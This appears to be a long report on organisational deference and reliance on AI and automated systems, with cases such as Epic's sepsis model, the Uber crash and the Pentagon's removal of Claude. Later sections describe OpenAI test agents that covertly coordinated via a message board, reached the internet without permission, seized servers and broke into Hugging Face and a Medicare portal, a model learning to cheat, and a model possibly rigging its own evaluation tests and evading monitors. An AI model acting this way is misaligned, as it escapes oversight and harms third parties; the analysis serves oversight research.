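In December 2019 High Court judge Peter Fraser found that errors in Horizon could cause apparent shortfalls, and Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions in 2024. The government began a 12-week call for evidence on the presumption in January 2025, according to New Law Journal's *Computer evidence under scrutiny* (2025).

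The old rule also had drawbacks, because most computers do work and requiring proof in every case can let guilty people go free for lack of a technical witness. The new rule is flawed because a court trusts a system nobody has examined as much as one that independent experts have tested. This flaw would probably be worse with AI systems, because even their developers often can't explain a particular output.

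### The sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic patient records, offered hospitals a program that scored each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before any independent team had published a large test.

In June 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published such a test, using 38,455 stays at their own hospital. They measured the chance that the program would give a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. Epic had told customers to expect 0.76 to 0.83, and the researchers found 0.63.

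They also found that, at a warning level Epic recommended, the program flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 183 of its 6,971 warnings, about one in 38, concerned patients with sepsis whom doctors had not already treated promptly.

Hospitals could reasonably think that Epic knew more than their own staff did. Each hospital that adopted the program also made it look safer to the next, although hospitals that relied on Epic's figures added no evidence beyond Epic's own. Hospitals had reasons besides deference to use the program, since it came with the records system, and the news site STAT reported that Epic had offered some hospitals financial incentives to use its algorithms.

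Epic objected that the Michigan researchers had not adjusted the program to their own hospital, as it advised customers to do. A randomised trial of about 600 emergency patients at MetroHealth in Cleveland, published in 2022, gives Epic some support. Staff gave antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours when they saw the program's warnings, compared with 3.0 hours when they did not. A hospital that switched the program off just because of Michigan's result would also have been deferring to an institution, in this case a well-known university.

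In October 2022 STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the program, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and recommended that hospitals train the program on their own patients before using it. A second Michigan study, in 2024, helped explain why the original version could look so good. Much of the time, the program had been detecting the doctors' own suspicions. It scored 0.87 over the whole hospital stay, but 0.53 using only data from before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a test they order when they already suspect infection.

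### Did OpenAI's safety board approve the releases?

OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint panel, the Deployment Safety Board, to review models before release. Former OpenAI staff and directors dispute whether Sam Altman described the panel's decisions accurately.

The first dispute concerns GPT-4. In March 2025 Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal that Altman had told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that the panel had approved three of the model's features. One director, Helen Toner, asked for the documents and found that the panel had approved only one of them. Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the India test as one of the red flags that led the directors to briefly dismiss Altman in 2023.

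The second became public in spring 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the panel. Asked whether that was true, she answered "No", according to TechYes (2026). She had checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's chief lawyer. Hagey had reported that Kwon was confused about where Altman had got that impression.

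Musk's lawyer went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. An expert witness said no board could accept such conduct. His answer is not evidence that it happened, because he was answering on the assumption that the claim was true, as Piedmont Exedra noted.

In its defence, OpenAI can point to its published safety framework and model evaluations. Its lawyers got Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee who criticised the India test, to agree that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Murati called her criticism "completely management related". In 2024 OpenAI announced that an outside law firm had found that Altman's dismissal did not arise from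 concerns about product safety. There was no written report of that review, according to Tech Brew, so outsiders have only the company's account of what it found.

In September 2024, a committee of OpenAI directors that did not include Altman gained the power to delay a release until it was satisfied about safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*.

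The testimony came from a lawsuit between commercial rivals, and nobody has shown that these episodes led to a harmful release. But they illustrate how people can accept a chief executive's remark instead of checking it. A colleague who took Altman's word that the lawyers had cleared a model would be deferring both to him and to lawyers she had never spoken to. By Murati's account, one conversation was enough to find out that the lawyers had not cleared it.

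### When is deference reasonable?

Nobody can verify everything, and the person with more standing usually knows more. Violato and colleagues acknowledge that hierarchy and obedience can be necessary for learning and professional practice. An operating team could not function if every student insisted on proof of every instruction.

Suppose a junior engineer judges correctly whether a system is safe 70% of the time, and a senior expert does so 90% of the time. Before either looks, safe and unsafe are equally likely. The engineer concludes that the system is unsafe, and the expert says it is safe. If the two judged independently, the odds that the expert is right are

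(0.9 × 0.3) : (0.1 × 0.7) = 0.27 : 0.07

or about 79%. The engineer should defer.

Suppose the expert may not have examined the system, and that he calls a system safe whenever he hasn't examined it. If there is only an even chance that he examined this one, the probability that it is unsafe is about 57%, and the engineer should keep her view. She should accept his judgment only if the chance that he examined it is above two in three. Her trust in him should depend as much on how likely he is to have examined the system as on how expert he is.

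Before deferring to a decision, it helps to ask who checked it, what they examined and what they found. In Robodebt's case, lawyers had examined income averaging in 2014 and found it unlawful. Epic had tested its own sepsis program, mostly out of public view. Toner was seeking the same kind of information when she requested documents. Deference is usually reasonable if people can answer these questions, but if each person names somebody else who must have checked, the decision rests on rank alone.

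A good answer does not rule out error. The Ombudsman's investigation of Robodebt was a real check, but it did not settle the most important question. Some checks, such as tests of whether a model can help build weapons, have to stay partly secret. In those cases, an outsider can reasonably ask only who did the work and whether they were free to report a bad result.

Deference can also stop people from adopting a useful system. Hospital staff may hear that "legal won't allow" an AI program and drop it, although no lawyer has reviewed it. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, and staff who have given up on a program have no reason to check whether the lawyers objected.

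## How does reliance on a system bias the decision to keep, restrict or withdraw it?

A hospital that rejects an AI program because of a rumour can reconsider the next month, but dropping a program that staff have used every day for three years is much harder. Part of that difficulty is a real drawback of withdrawal, which the hospital should take into account. But reliance also affects what the hospital knows about the program, because staff who depend on it catch fewer of its mistakes and may get worse at working without it.

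### Following the output

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A radiologist makes an *error of commission* when she reports a fracture because the program wrongly marked one, and an *error of omission* when she misses a fracture because the program didn't mark it.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested errors of commission with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had 10 or 7 seconds to identify pictured aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Two of the researchers had given the same test to 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022, and the study compared the cadets with 702 of those adults who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

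In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of rounds and the public in 9.0%. These percentages are of all the easier rounds, including those in which the AI was right. After adjusting for age, sex, knowledge of AI and practice scores, the researchers estimated that about 8% of cadets' answers and 18% of the public's followed the AI when it was wrong.

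The cadets also changed their answers more often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when they read that it was still being tested (4.6%). Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference to them. The public changed their answers about equally often in every case. Kahn and colleagues therefore call the cadets better calibrated, meaning that their trust varied with the evidence supporting it.

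The researchers suggest that military education may explain the gap, but say they cannot prove it. In the practice rounds, the cadets got 77% right and the public 52%, which is barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after adjusting for skill, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of it. The cadets also took the test three years after the public, when AI was more familiar, and none of them was a serving officer.

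The study's other main result is doubtful. Both groups apparently rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which the researchers took as a sign of algorithm aversion. They counted 516 trials for the cadets. Each of the 236 cadets had five easy rounds, and AI advice appeared in four of the nine versions of a round, so about 524 easy rounds had AI advice. The 516 trials therefore probably include nearly all of those rounds, even ones in which a cadet's first answer already matched the advice, leaving nothing to change.

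People may also follow a machine they don't especially trust. Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, gave 1,445 online workers simple image-sorting tasks in four studies. Workers could do these tasks perfectly without help, but a substantial share still followed the AI's wrong recommendations, partly because they felt uncomfortable disagreeing with it.

The set-up drew on research into social conformity. In the best-known experiments, in the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer. People gave that wrong answer too about a third of the time. It is more surprising that people would feel awkward about contradicting software, but online workers may have a reason to, because the client who supplied the AI often decides whether to pay them.

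The workers conformed less when they thought their decisions had a large effect on real life. This is mildly reassuring about a committee deciding whether to release a model, but less so about someone like the Austrian caseworker, who made decisions one after another all day, even though they mattered a great deal to the jobseekers.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more of these errors with a program that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A more accurate program can therefore lead to worse results. For example, if a program is wrong in 2% of cases and staff catch four of every five mistakes, 0.4% of cases go wrong. If an update halves the program's errors but staff check less carefully and catch only one in five, 0.8% go wrong.

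Automation bias also affects the decision to keep a program, because managers often judge a system by how often staff overrule it. If a program is wrong in 10% of cases and staff at first correct eight mistakes in ten, they overrule it in 8% of cases. If a year later they correct only two in ten, the rate falls to 2%. A manager who watches that rate will think the program has become four times as reliable, although its error rate is still 10%.

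### Losing the skill to work without it

An organisation that switches off an AI system needs something to fall back on, usually its own staff. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI into colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The AI points out possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The study covered only examinations the doctors did without it.

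Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the program arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. That is a drop of 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence of lost skill besides this. It is weak evidence about the cause because nobody assigned patients or periods at random, so the patients may have been different in the second period. For example, if doctors tended to use the program on the patients most likely to have adenomas, there would have been fewer adenomas to find in the others.

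A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without the program, then with it, and then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more.

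| Doctors | Before the program | With the program | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The program helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. Individually, six of the 13 doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same.

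Budzyń's doctors were still using the program on other patients when they did the unassisted examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary. The experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial are a weak test of this, because the program never improved their results and they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill. The inexperienced doctors are a better test, but three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

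Even a temporary loss of skill can mislead someone deciding whether to keep a program. Suppose a clinic found adenomas in 28% of patients before it bought a detection program and 30% with it. If its doctors' unassisted rate has since slipped to 22%, a week without the program will make it seem to add eight percentage points, although it originally added only two. If the doctors would recover their skill in a few months, the other six points are a short-term loss from withdrawing the program. If they wouldn't, the clinic needs the program more than it used to.

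### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

Replacing a system costs money and disrupts work, and whoever makes the decision should count both. Suppose the earlier system brings a benefit of 10 a year, and the chance that it causes a harm of 200 turns out to be 7% a year. Using it then loses 4 a year on average. If replacing it costs 6, a manager who looks only one year ahead will keep it. But if he makes the same comparison every year, he loses an average of 20 over five years to avoid paying 6 once.

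The US Department of Defense spent much of 2026 trying to remove Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The government had used Anthropic's models since 2024, and Anthropic was the first advanced AI developer to supply agencies that do classified work. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* cites BBC sources as saying that Claude had become part of the Maven Smart System, the department's main platform for organising intelligence. Analysts used Maven to go through satellite images and drone footage. Claude and other language models helped them identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for their superiors.

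The dispute was about who sets the limits on such a system. Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the defence department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the sequence of events from a court's opinion. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the company to accept the department's terms by the 27th, and it refused on the 26th. On 3 March he formally determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove it "as soon as practical" and within 180 days.

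Hegseth first announced a six-month limit on 27 February, one day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran. In March, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cited reporting that Claude was "deeply embedded" in military systems and that the Pentagon was still using it in the bombing campaign. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that in September the department was still preparing to move its classified work to other models. The BBC's sources said staff were still using Claude the week before the department confirmed it had stopped. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* dates the halt to eight months after the designation.

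The department has not explained why it missed its deadline. Lauren Kahn, the lead researcher of the West Point study and a former defence official, told the BBC that such systems are not plug-and-play and can be hard to remove once an organisation has integrated them. Other possible reasons are that few commanders would want to change their tools in the middle of a war, and that some staff may have expected a court to cancel the order.

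For those months, officials used a system in a war after formally calling it a security risk. If they believed the designation, reliance led them to accept the risk for longer than they had planned. If they didn't, the designation was not really a judgment about security.

Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, took the second view. On 27 August she ruled that the department had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. One of her reasons was that Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology, days before he called the company a risk. She thought this treated Anthropic as essential to national security instead of a threat to it. That argument is weak on its own, because an organisation that relies on a supplier can find it both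 essential and dangerous. But Lin also based her ruling on officials' own words, which she read as showing that they wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance".

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department in a separate case, according to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The two courts applied different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that Lin's case concerned interference by an "adversary", while the law before the appeals court covers interference by "any person". The majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic had bad motives.

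The majority had to find reasonable the department's fear that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use.

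That fear grows with reliance. A refusal would have mattered little if Claude had only drafted letters, but it matters far more when analysts use the model to help find targets in a war. In terms of the rule, reliance raises both H and the cost of leaving, so it can give an organisation a better reason to withdraw a system while making withdrawal harder.

In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless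 the full court rehears the case, the September decision lets the department keep excluding Claude.

### Users who want the old model back

A company that withdraws a model may also face objections from users who are attached to it. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. Many users objected. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others missed its warmth or wrote as if they had lost a friend. The next day Altman promised that paying users could keep GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored it within days. He wrote soon afterwards that people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier technology, and that suddenly removing models they depended on had been a mistake.

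The users' loss was real, so bringing the model back may have been right. But protest is a poor measure of how much good a model does, because a model can win defenders by flattering them. The A/B test that misled OpenAI in April had the same flaw. If the harm was that users had come to depend on the model, some of those who most wanted it back may have been among those it was harming.

Later that August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that his conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to his death. OpenAI has denied responsibility. The lawsuit does not prove its claims, but it concerns a kind of harm that the protests could not reveal.

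On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but this time the company kept to its date. The 0.1% figure understates the model's popularity, because by then only paying users could choose it. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users.

Even 2% is a small share, and the extra six months had given people time to move to newer models. However, the remaining users were probably the most attached, so their number is a poor measure of how much they lost. Altman had said in August that OpenAI would give plenty of notice before it retired the model, but it gave users 15 days.

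### When the model repairs its own tests

The people who evaluate a model can come to rely on it too. Anthropic staff who were short of time had Opus 4.6 repair the software that was testing it. They also used the model to analyse the results.

Anthropic itself noted that a *misaligned* model, meaning one with goals its developer did not intend, could influence the software meant to measure its abilities. It judged that this risk was not significant for Opus 4.6 because it believed that models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous and coherent goals of that kind, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this model.

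The second reason is partly circular. If a model with hidden goals had altered the tests, they might well have found no evidence of those goals. For example, if the chance of hidden goals was 2% before testing, and unaltered tests would detect them 80% of the time with no false alarms, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.4%. If a model with hidden goals would have successfully rigged the tests half of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to 1.2%. If it would always have succeeded, the chance stays at 2%.

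The first reason therefore matters most. It is not circular in the same way, because it depends on what Anthropic had learned from earlier models, not on tests of Opus 4.6. But the company wrote that its evaluation process "increasingly relies" on its models, so the same doubt may apply to some of that evidence, though probably less strongly.

Anthropic also had evidence from outside its own testing software. Outside groups had tested the model, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, and staff had used it in their daily work. This evidence makes deliberate tampering less plausible but doesn't rule it out. Apollo Research had been unable to reach a conclusion, and Anthropic itself found that Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without being noticed by automated monitors. That finding is about the model's abilities, but the argument for low risk depends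 heavily on the model not being inclined to use them this way.

Both of Anthropic's reasons also leave out ordinary mistakes. A model can introduce a bug into a test without having goals of its own, and Anthropic conceded that teams on compressed schedules may accept code changes they don't fully understand. Even if the model made these bugs at random, they could bias the results, because staff investigate and probably find a bug that makes a model look dangerous but have no reason to look for one that hides a failure. Anthropic's staff survey had a similar problem, since the company followed up only on the worrying answers.

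When staff rely on a system to repair the tests used to evaluate it, doubts about that system take more work to resolve. If staff had begun to distrust Opus 4.6 a few days before its release, they would have had to recheck its repairs to the tests before using those tests to find out whether their distrust was justified.

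## What do investigations show when several pressures act at once?

No accident is known to have followed from Anthropic's staff relying on Opus 4.6 to repair its own tests, so nobody has had to reconstruct how they came to do so. After an accident, investigators go back over such decisions one at a time. They did this for the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. OpenAI did it, mostly by itself, after AI agents it was testing in 2026 broke into another company's computers. (An *agent* is a model that works through a task on its own, using software tools.) In both cases several pressures may have acted together, but a technical fault, a missing procedure or a mistake can often explain the same decision.

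### Uber takes the second person out of the car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo driven by Uber's experimental software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The woman in the driver's seat, who was there to take over in an emergency, had been looking down at her phone.

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road. It adds that Uber assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators badly and did too little about *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. It also lists as contributing factors the pedestrian's crossing, which drugs may have influenced, and Arizona's weak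 oversight.

Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one who sat behind the wheel and watched the road and another who noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber's self-driving division then installed a tablet that made the notes easier to take, and it gave both jobs to the person at the wheel. The division told the NTSB that this was an operational decision that let it run more test cars. Fortune (2019) noted that rivals such as Cruise used two people.

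The division knew that its software was unfinished and would make mistakes. It also had a reassuring record. By the time of the crash, its cars had covered that route about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles if each trip was the full 11.2-mile loop. But at human drivers' rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a car ten times as dangerous would still have had about a 93% chance of driving that far without killing anyone.

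Uber's stated reason, getting more test miles from the same staff, is only weak evidence of time pressure, because a company might do that to save money even without a deadline. The lack of a safety procedure explains the decision to use one operator at least as well. The division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no experience of safety management, was also its safety manager, so the same person was responsible for running the cars and for asking whether one operator was enough.

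The second operator could have made a large difference. The NTSB found that the operator looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. If a colleague had looked away as often, and independently of her, both would have been looking away only about 12% of the time. Two bored people might distract each other, which would reduce the benefit, but few people would watch television at work with a colleague beside them.

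### Uber and the emergency braking

Volvo had built the car with its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever the experimental software was driving. Both companies told the NTSB that the two systems were incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

This was a real technical problem, and it explains the decision even without any pressure. But Uber solved it within nine months of the crash by changing its radars' frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system should take priority. It could probably have done so earlier if it had accepted a delay. A team would have put that work off if it was in a hurry or if it thought the operator was enough protection.

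Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in a good result. The system was also designed to handle pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, about the car's speed in the crash. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing group, recreated the scene on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard car again either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

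Uber had also limited how its software could brake. When the software detected an emergency that called for hard braking, it delayed braking for one second to check for a false alarm and to let the operator take over. It did not alert her when the delay began. If hard braking could no longer prevent the crash, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently.

Uber said it added the delay because false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently for no reason, which is a legitimate safety concern. In 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents involving its self-driving cars since September 2016, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, although false alarms did not necessarily cause these collisions.

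Slashdot's *At an All-Hands Meeting, Uber CEO Said The Company Deserves Some Fault* summarises a Business Insider investigation that gives a less flattering reason. It found that managers had pressed engineers to "tune" the car for a smoother ride before a big year-end demonstration, which meant not letting it respond to everything it detected. Both accounts may be true, since a car with fewer false alarms also gives a smoother ride. But the claim of schedule pressure comes from journalists' sources, and none of the NTSB's findings mentions a deadline.

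The one-second delay probably made no difference to whether the car hit Herzberg. The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and it limited how abruptly braking could begin. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, braking immediately within those limits would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to a little over 30, which she might have survived.

The more serious fault came earlier. The software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movement each time the classification changed. When Uber simulated the crash with software from six months later, the car began braking more than four seconds before impact and stopped in time.

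A gap in experimental software can occur without pressure, but Uber's self-driving division knew that jaywalkers were a danger. It trained its operators to deal with them, and operators told the NTSB that they encountered them routinely. The division relied on the operator to handle the danger after making her the only person in the car.

### The operator, and the warning about operators

The operator had a television show streaming on her phone for the whole trip. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and looked back up for the last time about a second before the impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

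This is the strongest evidence of reliance in either case. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, often enough to become complacent. But the evidence also fits plain misconduct. Complacency may explain why an operator's attention drifts, but she had chosen to start the show, and company rules banned phones at the wheel. The NTSB called one of her earlier glances, which lasted 26.5 seconds, "a clear example of deliberate engagement in visual distraction".

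A camera in the car pointed at the operator, but supervisors usually watched the recordings only after somebody reported a problem. Even so, they had found 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and had retrained nine and dismissed nine. Nobody had ever reported this operator, and she had received an award for her work in the last quarter of 2017. Once she worked alone, nobody was in the car to report her, so removing the second operator also weakened Uber's main way of finding out that the first one wasn't watching the road.

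Fear of retaliation evidently did not stop at least one manager from trying to escalate. Days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager, emailed the project's leaders about "poor behavior" by safety drivers and proposed putting a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018). Sherman (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*, adds that Miller also warned of frequent accidents in the email.

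The leaders had only a few days to act on his email. That was too little time to hire and train dozens of operators, but enough to park the cars, which Uber did at all its test sites the day after the crash. Nobody outside the company knows who had read the email by 18 March or how many similar complaints the same people had received. The email seems prophetic now partly because of hindsight bias.

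Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, later told staff several times that "we have screwed up", as Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'* reported. In 2019 prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The NTSB traced Uber's failures to an "inadequate safety culture". This explanation is close to circular. The poor culture is supposed to explain why the division rarely checked its operators, but the evidence for that culture is that the division had no safety plan, rarely checked its operators and skipped its own drug tests. The phrase fairly summarises what was missing, but it doesn't show whether managers left these things out because they were rushed, because they trusted the software, or because nobody there had ever run a safety programme.

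### OpenAI's agents and the warnings before July

OpenAI's account of its own case is more about machines than people. In the summer of 2026, the company was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more active research model that it never meant to release. It ran the tests in an isolated system and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Between 11 and 13 July, agents running on these models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

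The table follows the human side of the story, as OpenAI gave it in its technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The board's existence was still "not apparent" to the leaders handling the incident of 5 July |
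| 27 June | Responders had traced a security alert to a hacking test whose agents were using a message board and moving around the network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | Agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal server | Responders took it offline, rebuilt it and closed the gaps they had found |
| 7 July | The known gaps were closed | The company restarted the hacking tests |
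| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in by an unknown attacker | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | A new alert led to evidence that matched Hugging Face's | Responders began stopping the tests within six hours, told Hugging Face the next day and the public the day after |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the episode as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

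The decision of 27 June is the easiest to criticise. The on-call staff knew that agents were doing things nobody had asked them to do. Stopping would only have delayed the test, so under the rule used throughout this report, only the harm from the delay counts against stopping. If a day's delay does harm of 0.5, and a pause would prevent a break-in that does harm of 200, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a break-in is above 0.25%.

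The staff also had an innocent explanation. A hacking test produces activity that looks like hacking, and a responder who halted every test that set off an alarm might never let one finish. Ambiguity is therefore the pressure that best fits this decision. OpenAI's own explanation is similar. It wrote that such behaviour does "not always fit neatly" into its categories of safety and security incidents, and it is now writing rules for which signs require escalation and who may stop a test. This also describes a missing procedure, which is hard to separate from ambiguity in this decision, because the evidence would have been much less ambiguous if rules had told staff how to classify an agent that leaves notes for other agents.

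It isn't clear that stopping the tests on 27 June would have prevented the attack. OpenAI stopped them a week later, but its agents reached the internet again on 8 July, the day after the restart. A pause helps only if people use it to find out what is wrong. The security team treated the incident as a set of security holes in a server and closed them competently, but this didn't change the agents' habit of looking for holes and telling one another about them.

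The sighting in late May was possibly more important. OpenAI reports that the research model behind most of the attack was being trained while agents were using the first message board, and that being rewarded for cheating in training may have made the model more likely to cheat in the tests. If the team that noticed the behaviour in May had got the training stopped, the model might never have learned to cheat. But OpenAI has published less about this step than about any other. Its account does not establish whether the team told anyone, or whether someone was told and thought it unimportant.

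### Was OpenAI in a hurry?

OpenAI restarted the tests two days after it opened a security incident over agents that had taken control of one of the company's servers. The technical report mentions no deadline, and OpenAI did not intend to release the research model, so a launch date for that model cannot explain why the restart looks rushed. Engineers often restore a service as soon as they believe they have fixed it, so a mistaken diagnosis would have led to the same restart even without pressure to hurry.

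The people running the tests may also have deferred to the security team. Once that team had declared the server safe, the testers had a reason to think somebody had checked it. This is plausible, and resembles how people put less effort into inspecting circuit boards that a robot had already inspected, but nothing in OpenAI's account confirms it.

OpenAI's response to the final alert shows that it could act quickly. On 19 July responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert. By then agents were taking control of OpenAI's own cloud systems, which was harder to explain innocently than the evidence of 27 June. OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the break-in on 21 July, one day after finding the link. These responses make a general reluctance to escalate seem unlikely, although Hugging Face had already made the break-in public and was also investigating it.

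OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), concentrates on why the agents cheated. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's conclusion that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The consultancy IANS instead treats it as a failure of incident response in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). The two readings are compatible, since alignment helps explain why the agents attacked, and incident response helps explain why people who had seen the warnings let the tests continue.

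OpenAI arranged an outside investigation, but it was not designed to test the company's account of its staff's decisions. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published 91 pages on the incident in August. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Many of the key events happened that week, but the period leaves out the sighting in May, the advice of 27 June, the repair of 5–6 July and the response after the attack. It covers the restart and then six days in which nobody at the company had noticed anything. Almost all that is known about the human decisions therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

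### The Medicare portal

OpenAI was much slower to report another incident externally. On 18 June its agents accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. On 6 October an OpenAI executive called it "not good enough".

The delay between discovery and report was at least ten days, and up to 40 if the discovery came on 1 August. In the Hugging Face case, the company passed on what it knew the day it made the connection.

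Fear of blame could explain the difference. In July another company had already announced the break-in, so OpenAI could not have stayed silent for long. A company that finds an intrusion the victim may not have noticed has more to lose by disclosing it, and can more easily tell itself that it needs to check the facts further. If the agents had barely touched the portal, staff may also have disagreed about whether there was anything to report.

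A missing procedure could also explain the delay. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI listed telling affected organisations among the decisions for which it still had to settle who was responsible. It told Australia fifteen days later. The general problem was foreseeable by then, since the company had been dealing with the Hugging Face case for over a month. But decisions are often late because nobody has clear responsibility for them, and that requires no bad motive. The dates alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, though messages between the staff who found the access and the people who decided when to report it might.

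### What staff and former staff say

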